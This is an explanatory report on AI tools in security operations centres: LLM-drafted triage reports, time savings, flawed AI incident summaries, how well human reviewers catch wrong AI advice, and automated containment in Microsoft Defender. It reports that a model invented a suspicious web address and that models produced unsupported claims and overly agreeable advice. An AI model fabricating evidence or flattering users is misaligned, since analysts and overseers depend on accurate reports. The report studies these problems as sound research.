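A team could write such knowledge into the system prompt. One analyst did something similar in conversation, telling the Companion that addresses ending in the university's own domain weren't malicious. But an instruction to treat every tunnel as harmless would also let an attacker's tunnel through. An attack is unlikely given the base rate, but it can't be ruled out on a particular laptop. An analyst who closes the fifteenth such ticket from memory runs the same risk. The Companion can often identify the device's owner, so someone could ask that person about the tunnel.

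In seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign, but the researchers found only one clear mistake by the Companion. Its draft reported a known piece of malware as being on the computer, when the alert had mentioned it only as background. In four of the other tickets, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic. The Companion labelled these attempts malicious, while the analysts closed them as benign because nothing had got through. A team has to decide how to label blocked attacks before it can measure agreement.

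### Why screenshots mattered

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first, putting only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. It presented its lookup results as text, which analysts didn't accept even though it was correct. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand, which cancelled out the time saved.

On May 28 the researchers added a browser that opens the web page behind each lookup and takes a screenshot. Use then grew, and analysts used the Companion for 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of tracking. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change.

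A language model can write that a reputation service flagged an address when it didn't, and a reader can't catch the false claim without repeating the lookup. The model in this study produced only text, so it could not have made up the screenshots in the drafts. The screenshots also gave reviewers the evidence they expected, because analysts had always attached them to their own reports.

The screenshots probably caused much of the change, but three earlier tickets are too few to compare properly. Analysts were also getting used to the tool, and the researchers introduced a new report layout in July. Layout alone seems to have had a large effect on how much text analysts kept. The median similarity between draft and final report was 70% under the original instructions, 94% under revised instructions that changed only the layout, and 98% under instructions that analysts wrote themselves. A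 report written from scratch scores about 50% on this scale. The three groups involved different analysts and tickets, but a high score may mainly mean that the draft looked the way the analyst wanted.

A screenshot proves what a source returned, but not that the Companion ran the right search. If the Companion searches the wrong log and finds nothing, the screenshot of the empty result is still genuine, but it gives the analyst a chance to notice the mistake. One analyst saw such a screenshot and told the Companion that it had found nothing because it had searched only one kind of log.

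Analysts also can't use screenshots to check claims that didn't come from a lookup. In one draft, the model invented a suspicious web address that fitted the pattern described in the alert but appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in just 17 of the 108 tickets, so they never asked that kind of question about most drafts. One case isn't enough to show how often people would catch such inventions. Measuring that takes experiments with deliberately wrong advice.

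### How much time it saves

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. These three handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

| Analyst | Own estimate without the Companion | Median time with it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket | 7.6 minutes |
| A5 | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 20.6 minutes |

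The figures indicate that the first two analysts saved time. A5 reported saving ten minutes a ticket, but the figures show a saving only if most of the tickets were complex. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working, and the times without the Companion are estimates from memory.

In a smaller test, described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an earlier version of the Companion. They reported an average time saving of about 40%, although their listed times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with help, a saving of about 35%.

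The time saved depended heavily on which method the researchers tried first, because a second attempt at a ticket is always easier. The Companion cut the time by 56% when they had already worked the ticket by hand, but by only 4% when they used it first. A fairer comparison uses only first attempts, which averaged about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the Companion, a saving of 37%, on four tickets each. The researchers were timing a tool they had built themselves, but a saving of about a third on routine tickets fits both studies.

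### When analysts choose what to ask

The Companion produces a verdict whether or not the analyst wants one. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied what analysts request when they can ask for anything, using 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

Analysts most often wanted help with a command, usually an explanation of what it did, which accounted for 31% of queries. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned scripts and other code. Only about 4% were requests for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to get evidence and decide for themselves, and they advise that tools show evidence before recommendations.

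The university analysts' habit of keeping the evidence and cutting the recommendation fits that conclusion. But GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. A model given one command without the surrounding logs can't judge an incident well, so analysts had good reason not to ask for a verdict even if they wanted one. The study also didn't measure whether the answers were correct or made anyone faster. eSentire helped fund it, and one enthusiastic analyst sent about 600 of the queries.

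### Summaries that leave things out or make them up

After an incident, an analyst writes a summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Handing this task to an AI system seems safe because the investigation is finished and all the facts are in the ticket. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, with 18 Google analysts and 50 past incidents.

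In 211 side-by-side comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time and one written entirely by AI 39%. They reported that the AI summary left out important details in 35% of comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. One AI summary gave the impression that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the malware's first stage had run. Another described a project owner as working to improve security, which nothing in the ticket supported. Analysts found factual errors in the human summary in only 4% of comparisons, but in 41% they said the AI summary had more complete information.

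These error rates are for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and newer models very likely do better. Some of the omissions probably also came from the instructions, which called for two or three sentences without technical words and so left little room for the details that analysts missed most.

Kramer and colleagues then had analysts correct AI drafts. Two other analysts preferred the corrected drafts to the original human summaries 77% of the time. Part of that advantage may be because analysts wrote the originals during ordinary work, while the people correcting the drafts knew they were in a study and had instructions on what a good summary contains. The participants had also written summaries from scratch under the study conditions, but the final comparison didn't include them. Correcting a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but that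 difference could be due to chance.

One participant valued writing the summary because it forced a last check that the investigation had answered its original questions and that the story made sense. An analyst who signs a fluent AI-written draft can skip that check without noticing. A separate worry is how this affects analysts' skills over the years.

More recent work suggests that unsupported statements remain a problem, at least in the neighbouring field of mobile forensics. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) broke six AI-drafted reports on the contents of Android phones into 612 separate claims. The evidence supported 424 of them, while 163 had no support and four contradicted it. In one of the two cases studied, the evidence contained no facts that belonged in a report, but the models still wrote 65 claims. Many SOC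 alerts also involve no real threat, so a drafting tool has to be able to report that it found nothing.

Software can catch some unsupported claims before a person reads the draft. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a structured list of evidence, splits the finished report into claims and compares each claim with the list. If too few match, the model rewrites the report. In a test network, this cut the share of unsupported claims from 32% to 8%. But the list comes from an automated detection system, and if that system misreads an attack, a report can match the list perfectly and still be wrong.

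### The Cloud Security Alliance test

Measuring accuracy requires cases with known answers, which the university study lacked. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud security, used such cases in its study *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The association randomly assigned 148 security staff to investigate two simulated alerts, either with the vendor Dropzone AI's product or by hand with ordinary security tools. One alert concerned access to a cloud storage folder and the other a series of failed sign-ins.

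The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), and the times come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. Accuracy here means correctly deciding whether the case needed further action.

| | By hand | With Dropzone AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage alert, correct decisions | 68% | 97% |
| Storage alert, average time | 105 minutes | 58 minutes |
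| Sign-in alert, correct decisions | 63% | 85% |
| Sign-in alert, average time | 78 minutes | 30 minutes |

Dropzone AI says on its own page that it commissioned this study. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says that Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content. Random assignment makes the result stronger evidence than a customer survey, but a vendor that commissions a test has an interest in scenarios that suit its product.

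The differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear how far they apply to daily work. Both cases were escalated alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so they offer little evidence about the harmless alerts that fill most of a queue. The Alliance also attributes a drop in thoroughness between the first case and the second to fatigue. Analysts working by hand covered 29% fewer of the expected steps in the second case, against 16% fewer for those with the product. But the two cases were different alerts, which could also explain the drop, and two investigations are much less work than a full shift.

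The analysts' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though about a third of the decisions made by hand were wrong. (The article also gives higher accuracy for the manual group, 86% and 81%, which contradicts the Alliance's own figures.) A SOC therefore can't rely on a second review of only the reports that analysts flag as uncertain.

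The test compared analysts working by hand with analysts using the product, but had no group in which the product worked alone. The assisted analysts may have corrected the product's mistakes or just copied its conclusions. A team would have to score the product's own verdicts on the same cases to find out what the analyst's review adds.

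## How well people catch a wrong recommendation

The usual safeguard around AI in a SOC is an analyst who can reject its recommendations. The analyst approves isolating a laptop, signs a drafted report or confirms that an alert is harmless. But people tend to check less when they have automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They have studied it in aviation and medicine for decades, but the experiments on security decisions are recent and small.

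### Trusting too much and too little

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Suppose an agent recommends dismissing the alert from the accountant's laptop because the IT department installed new software that morning. IT did install software, but on other computers. The analyst could discover this in a minute by checking the installation list, but approves the dismissal because the explanation sounds right.

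An analyst makes an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag. Suppose the agent correctly identifies an alert as an attack and lists two infected laptops. A third laptop contacted the same address, but its traffic was recorded in a log the agent never searched. The analyst isolates the two listed laptops and closes the case. This kind of error is harder to guard against because everything the analyst sees on the screen is correct.

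People can also ignore a tool that is usually right, which researchers call disuse or under-reliance. An analyst who has closed forty false alarms about the nightly backup may close the next alert without investigating, although this time an intruder is copying the files. False alarms often cause disuse, according to the human-factors research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors that defer to other tools. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in software that finds underwater mines in sonar images. Designers make the software raise many false alarms so that it misses few mines, but the false alarms may lead operators to rely on it less.

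The same trade-off applies to SOC tools. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied how SOC staff view language models. One practitioner wanted developers to tune the models towards false positives, which works only as long as people keep reading the alarms.

### Experiments with students and volunteers

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) asked 34 volunteers to judge whether emails were phishing and 24 to judge whether samples of network traffic were intrusions. None were professional security analysts. Each person judged half the cases alone and half with a language model they could question. The model was Llama2-7B for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic.

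| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, model alone | 60% | 100% |
| Phishing, person alone | 73% | 91% |
| Phishing, person with model | 77% | 94% |
| Intrusion, model alone | 100% | 50% |
| Intrusion, person alone | 73% | 59% |
| Intrusion, person with model | 78% | 75% |

The largest gain was in intrusion recall, so people with the model missed fewer attacks. But each person judged only two traffic samples alone and then two with help, so practice may explain part of the gain. In the phishing task, the researchers varied the order.

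The researchers also counted 28 cases in which someone changed a wrong answer to match the model's correct advice. In eight cases, three with emails and five with traffic, someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice. In another 14, someone kept a wrong answer although the model had given the right one. Ignoring good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than following bad advice. This doesn't show that the volunteers were too sceptical, because only 9% of the model's answers about emails and 13% of those about traffic were wrong, which gave people few chances to be misled. The paper doesn't report how often people correctly rejected wrong advice, which is needed to calculate a catch rate.

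Volunteers had nearly five times the odds of following the model's verdict on an email when it was phrased definitively (a regression coefficient of 1.57). The researchers had already instructed the models to stick to their own analysis, because overly agreeable models had swayed people's decisions in pilot tests.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven did six tasks unaided, and ten could use any language model. The groups differed most on a legitimate message, which 18% of the unaided group and 88% of the aided group recognised as harmless. Several aided students chose a plausible but wrong defence on one hard question, where the right answer was to share threat intelligence with other organisations. The aided group also tended to recommend redundancy (spare systems) against stealthy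 long-term intrusions, where it helps little.

This pattern fits the idea that fluent advice helps with routine questions and misleads on subtle ones, but the study can't establish it. Pekaric and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong advice, and students who had the model could choose not to use it. The groups were also small and differed in average age (31 and 27 years).

The Dutch experiment controlled the advice more tightly. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight reports each on software flaws, adapted from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report came with a recommendation to rate the chance of attack as medium or high. The researchers attributed half of the recommendations to a human analyst with over 15 years' experience and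 half to "HackHunter", a machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. They made half of all the recommendations wrong by switching the centre's own rating.

Over the 456 judgements, an AI label almost doubled the odds that a student disagreed (a coefficient of 0.65, p = 0.001). Switching the rating raised those odds by only about 40%, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The students therefore responded more to the label than to whether the advice was right, even though the report they were given contained the evidence. Students with security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing, but the analysis doesn't show whether they were better at telling good advice from bad.

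The effect of the label could have another explanation. In the published schedule for the first measurement, every recommendation with a human name amounted to a "medium" rating and every one with the AI name amounted to "high". Unless other measurements reversed that pairing, the students may have been objecting to high ratings rather than to AI. The pairing doesn't explain their weak response to wrong ratings, since half of the recommendations under each name were wrong.

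### What is known about professionals

In *Less is more*, Mbaka and Tuma (2026) asked 41 students and 68 practitioners hired through the freelance site Upwork to judge possible attacks on a software system. Each participant read 20 descriptions, ten realistic and ten bogus, and tried to pick out the realistic ones. About half could consult a language model. Each row of the table averages two groups, one with a diagram of the system and one without.

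| | Realistic threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Students without the model | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Students with the model | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| Practitioners without the model | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Practitioners with the model | 8.5 | 4.8 |

All the students with a model took its first answer. They accepted more real threats and more bogus ones, so their total score hardly changed. The model made no significant difference for the practitioners, but this is not good evidence that they caught its mistakes, because they accepted most of the bogus threats with or without it. In a separate trial, one practitioner based most judgements on ChatGPT but rated it only neutral because it was "just agreeing with everything".

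The task resembles a design review more than alert triage. The closest evidence on triage itself is *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), which tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC without any AI. Each analyst had half an hour for six real cases from their own systems. They classified 60 of 72 correctly (83%) but correctly explained only 22. In one case, a harmless alert caused by software developers, 11 analysts were right but only one could explain why.

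An analyst who reaches the right answer by intuition may do well on familiar alerts. Catching a wrong recommendation is harder because the analyst has to find a reason to reject a written argument. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who gave good explanations. One of the weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but had not looked at the detailed fields in the alerts.

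Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives working SOC analysts deliberately wrong AI advice and counts how often they catch it. The university study by Banstola and colleagues had no known correct answers, and the Cloud Security Alliance test did not plant errors in the product's reports. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than invented facts, and the paper calls for a comparison of junior and senior analysts under time pressure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work.

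Studies of other professions offer a rough guide. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

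Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an identification task. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds.

People may do better in ordinary work than they did in the mammogram study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it had experts doing a task from their own job, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Where experts did their own work and still showed the bias, it was much weaker. A 2017 meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the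 likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. SOC analysts have expertise and a stake in the outcome, so they may well do better than the radiologists did, though that is only a guess.

### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

A reviewer who has to approve or reject 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test had about five minutes per case and still answered one in six wrongly or not at all. At five minutes each, 400 cases would take more than 33 hours, or over four shifts.

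In 72 seconds a person can read a short summary and perhaps open one or two records. That is enough to spot a claim that contradicts the alert, but not to repeat a search. The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure itself makes people more trusting. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less.

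The number of errors that get past the reviewer depends on two rates. The machine makes wrong recommendations at some error rate, *e*, and the reviewer notices some share of them, the catch rate *c*. Out of *N* recommendations, the number of wrong ones that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If a machine makes 400 recommendations with an error rate of 10%, 40 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% catches 32 of these errors and misses eight. The table shows how many errors get through for other combinations.

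| Machine's error rate | Wrong recommendations, of 400 | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 |

The right-hand columns are realistic. When the advice was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in about 20% of cases, and the very experienced ones in nearly half.

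A more accurate machine doesn't always reduce the number of errors that get past the reviewer. If a vendor halves the error rate from 10% to 5% and the reviewer relaxes, so that the catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, the number of errors that get through in 400 recommendations rises from eight to ten. If the catch rate dropped only to 60%, the number would stay at eight. But a large enough improvement outweighs any loss of attention. With an error rate below 2%, fewer than eight errors get through even if nobody reviews the recommendations.

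These totals combine wrong dismissals and needless escalations, so a team should calculate each separately. Reviewers also can't catch errors in alerts they never see. If the 400 recommendations they review are all escalations, they will catch none of the wrong dismissals.

### Why reviewers may catch less as machines improve

One reason is that errors become rare. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each recommendation meets a wrong one every 12 minutes on average if the machine's error rate is 10%, and every two hours if it is 1%. At 0.1%, more than two shifts pass between errors on average, so on most days careful checking finds nothing.

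Long runs of good advice also seem to make people check a tool less. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports on people sorting alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants who saw a run of correct recommendations early on moved towards near-automatic acceptance and decided faster. Those who met an early error kept checking and overruling the tool even after it had improved. However, the paper gives no sample size, and not all participants were SOC analysts. It also says everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it hard to see how only some of them met an early error. The result is best treated as a plausible description of behaviour that doesn't establish the size of the effect.

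Deferring to a good machine can also be reasonable. Suppose a machine makes 400 yes-or-no recommendations in a shift and gets 1% wrong. A reviewer judging alone would get 17% wrong, the rate for analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test when unanswered cases count as errors. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer and the machine will disagree about 71 times, and the reviewer will be right in only about three of those cases. A reviewer who always overruled the machine would make 68 errors, compared with four for the machine alone.

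If the machine were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer would be right much more often when the two disagreed, in about a third of cases. As machines improve, reviewers learn from experience that their doubts are usually mistaken and stop acting on them, including the few that are justified.

The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Improvements tend to remove obvious mistakes first, and some of those left happen because the agent never retrieved the decisive record. The reviewer then works from the same incomplete evidence, so they are more likely to repeat the agent's mistake and even less likely to catch it.

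Wrongly dismissing an alert does more harm than wrongly escalating one, so a team can let reviewers escalate on suspicion alone but require a written reason for lowering a verdict. In practice, reviewers may lower verdicts more often than they raise them, as the university analysts did.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers have proposed hiding the AI's recommendation until the analyst has entered a verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the answer, reduces over-reliance.

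Giving a verdict before seeing the machine's does not always stop people from adopting wrong advice. The volunteers in Tariq and colleagues' study who adopted wrong advice had started out with the right answer. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also made their own identification before they saw any advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. However, recording the first verdict lets the team count how often analysts change their entry after seeing the machine's, for example from "malicious" to "benign", and later check who was right.

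This method takes time because the analyst has to investigate each case to reach a verdict worth comparing, and the AI system was supposed to save that work. At five minutes per case, a reviewer can do this for 96 of the 400 recommendations and has no time for the rest. The method makes more sense for a random sample, or for actions that would do serious damage if wrong, than for the whole queue.

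### Sources, confidence and explanations

Adding an explanation is the most popular remedy, but also the least reliable. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it when checking the machine's output was easier than doing the task alone. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, since the same model writes both. In the phishing experiment, 98% of the model's responses pointed to specific parts of the email, but the volunteers still followed some of the responses that were wrong.

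There is better evidence for giving analysts sources they can open, because this makes checking easier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer with 72 seconds will probably check a recommendation if the source is one click away, but not if checking requires a new search. The university analysts' acceptance of the Companion's screenshots is consistent with this, though it shows only that they used the evidence, not that it helped them catch errors.

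Some claims are hard to check even with good links. An analyst can confirm "IT installed this program at 9:10" in seconds from the installation record, but confirming "No other computer contacted this address" takes about as long as establishing it in the first place, and claims like this lead to errors of omission. The screen can at least show which logs the agent searched, over what period and with what terms, so that the analyst can see a gap in the search.

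A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts marked "90% confident" are right. An uncalibrated score mostly makes the recommendation more persuasive. In the simulation by Malamas and Koutras, participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and a steady stream of high-confidence output led them to start accepting recommendations automatically sooner.

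Even a perfectly calibrated score is easy to misread when attacks are rare. An alert scored "99% likely to be harmless" can seem safe to dismiss, though it still has a 1% chance of being an attack. With the invented costs used earlier, $10 to review an alert and $100,000 for a missed attack, dismissing an alert without review is cheaper only if the score is above 99.99%. Few teams have enough confirmed attacks to check whether a score that high is accurate. Showing the expected cost of dismissing the alert beside the cost of reviewing it, $1,000 against $10 for a 99% score, would give the analyst a better reason to look.

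## Letting software isolate computers and lock accounts

While software waits for an analyst's approval, an attacker can move to other machines. With automatic containment, the software acts at once and a person can undo the action afterwards. Few teams allow this. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions on its own, while 70% required a person's approval.

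### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Microsoft's Defender security software has a containment feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, Defender first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. In the accountant's case, the incident might include the scripting tool on the laptop and the odd sign-in to the mailbox. Defender then identifies which computers and accounts the attacker controls and acts on those.

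| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks traffic between the suspicious computer and others that Defender protects |
| Isolate a device (preview) | Cuts nearly all of the computer's network traffic, but keeps its link to Defender |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account |
| Contain a user | Leaves the account enabled but limits what it can reach on protected computers |

Defender takes these actions only above a confidence threshold, which Microsoft puts at 99% or higher. The figure is the precision, or the share of actions that hit real threats, measured on data from working systems, so about one containment action in 100 may hit something harmless. A company with unusual software can have a much higher error rate than the average across customers. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses, since a detector can be right nearly every time by acting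 only on the most obvious cases.

Before releasing a new detector, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, which records the actions it would have taken without taking them. Microsoft then releases the detector gradually while its experts keep reviewing the results. A customer's security team can undo any action and can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against exemptions.

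In a case study of the direct-selling company QNET, Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert, taking 102 seconds to decide and 26 to carry out the isolation. Microsoft observed no further activity from the malicious program. This is a vendor's account of one success, and the 128 seconds don't include the time before the alert. Microsoft's timeline shows that the user opened the malicious file some time earlier.

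Defender's "semi" automation level can mislead a team that wants to approve actions first. Microsoft notes that attack disruption still acts without approval at that level. To prevent this, the team has to set a group of devices to "no automated response". Other automation can also undo Defender's actions. For example, a script that makes sure every current employee has a working account may re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled.

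Undoing an action can take more work than the settings suggest. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) of Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration tests, repeatedly attacked a test network of eight machines protected by Defender. Their software could release isolated computers automatically, but someone had to release contained users by hand on Microsoft's website.

Defender's behaviour also changed during testing. Between two test attacks run two days apart with the same settings, the number of attempts blocked by its automatic containment rose from 111 to 991. Alerts left over from earlier tests probably explain part of the rise, because counts were much lower once the researchers began clearing them. Even then, the count in one trial went from 71 to 924. Nearly all the blocked attempts came from a single contained account, so the increases don't show that Defender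 contained more users, but they do show that a team can't rely on one test to predict how the feature will behave a week later.

### What the 2026 preview covers

Automatic isolation is the newest of the four actions. Microsoft introduced it in May 2026, according to its release note, *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026). Before that, Defender could cut off a user or block traffic to a suspicious device, but an analyst had to order full isolation.

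The preview covers only end-user workstations that the company manages through Defender. It excludes servers, critical systems and domain controllers (the servers that check an organisation's sign-ins), according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. Customers can also let chosen services keep working on an isolated computer.

iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation ends automatically after a set time and that staff can end it sooner. The time limit keeps a wrongly isolated laptop from staying offline because everyone forgot about it. But if the laptop is infected and nobody cleans it before the time runs out, the attacker's program may get its connection back. Windows shows users a notice that their computer has been isolated, but macOS and Linux don't, so people on those systems may mistake the isolation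 for a network fault.

### The case for acting without approval

Intruders now often move faster than a person can investigate. CrowdStrike (2026) found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to another, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, which sells automated response, found an average of 34 minutes among its customers, and the fastest data theft it recorded took six minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

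Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, investigated more than 750 major incidents and found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier (KBI.Media, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026). In a later report, CrowdStrike (2026) described a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

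Intruders typically spread faster than security teams can investigate. The average investigation in Kohgadai's survey lasted about 75 minutes. According to CrowdStrike's figures, a typical intruder reaches a second machine long before then. Greene, of the SANS Institute, reports that 68% of organisations detect attacks on user accounts within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. The delay is likely to be worst at night, when few analysts are on duty.

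Advocates add that a wrongly isolated laptop can be back on the network within minutes, while nobody can retrieve stolen data. A practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* thought delay was riskier than a wrong classification by a language model, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that defenders can keep up only if AI detects and removes threats without waiting for approval at every step. Aubley runs Sevii, which sells a product that does this.

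Most of these times come from companies that sell faster response. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, cautions that each company's figures reflect its own clients and may not match another organisation's. The comparisons with human teams are even less reliable. ReliaQuest reports that containment takes four minutes with automation and 16 hours without it, but a year earlier it put the time without automation at 6.3 hours. The increase probably reflects a change in the mix of customers and incidents rather than slower analysts.

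Comparing full automation with fully manual work also leaves out the most relevant alternative, in which software prepares the isolation and an analyst approves it with a click. If an analyst at QNET had taken five minutes to approve Defender's decision, the computer would have been offline about seven minutes after the first alert, still well before the average intruder moves on. Both that response and Defender's 128-second response would have been too late for an intruder who moves on in 27 seconds. Skipping approval therefore helps most against attacks that take a few minutes, and whenever nobody is available to approve the isolation.

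*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in investigations by Google-owned Mandiant, the median time between a break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group still has to do its damage afterwards, so defenders have more than 22 seconds to respond.

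In the same investigations, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as IT workers. Faster containment does little in those cases until someone detects the intruder.

### The case for asking first

People who want human approval first mostly object that the software doesn't know enough about the business. An analyst may know that an administrator is testing passwords today, or that the accountant has to pay wages by noon. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of the security firm BlueVoyant argues that the relevant information is scattered across many tools and that unclear signals often need human judgement. Petrillo, whose firm sells security services, recommends AI that assists analysts.

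Advocates of automation reply that a team can record such facts in advance and, as Aubley proposes, set different rules for workstations, production servers and critical systems. An analyst with 72 seconds for each decision may not look up the wage deadline either. Recording facts in advance works for those that stay the same, such as which server runs the payroll, but less well for a test that somebody arranged that morning and mentioned only to a colleague.

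Another objection is that containment interrupts legitimate work. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a noncommercial academic design that keeps a person in charge whenever a response may interrupt a legitimate service or the evidence is too weak to justify automatic action. Waiting until the next day for an account to be unlocked is no great problem for someone who can work on something else, but it could be serious for a nurse who needs patient records.

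The usual way to limit disruption is to choose milder actions. Security practitioners who assessed *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an automated defence tested by its developers, favoured frequent, low-impact steps over stronger blocking. One said that operators of large networks mostly respond by withdrawing privileges, especially from spare administrator accounts, because this disrupts the network least. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) applies a similar preference to an AI agent's permissions. The agent can search logs freely, but a second agent must check its reasoning before it takes reversible steps such as quarantining an inbox. An analyst must click a button to approve the most serious actions.

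Responsibility is harder to settle. Petrillo wants a person to be accountable for each decision, and worries that organisations may give up that accountability in exchange for AI that is still maturing. Advocates can answer that accountability moves to whoever switched the feature on and chose its limits, and that a log shows what the software did. SENTINEL-RL's log, for instance, records the evidence, confidence score and policy version behind every action.

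Commercial products don't always show why they acted. Prinos and Brush found that customers could not see why Defender's classifier had contained a user. A manager who has to explain a lost morning's work can show what happened and who enabled the feature, but not why the software contained that user. A record of approval can also mislead if it doesn't show the technical result. If an analyst approves a block that fails because of a firewall error, the ticket reads "approved" while the attacker is still connected.

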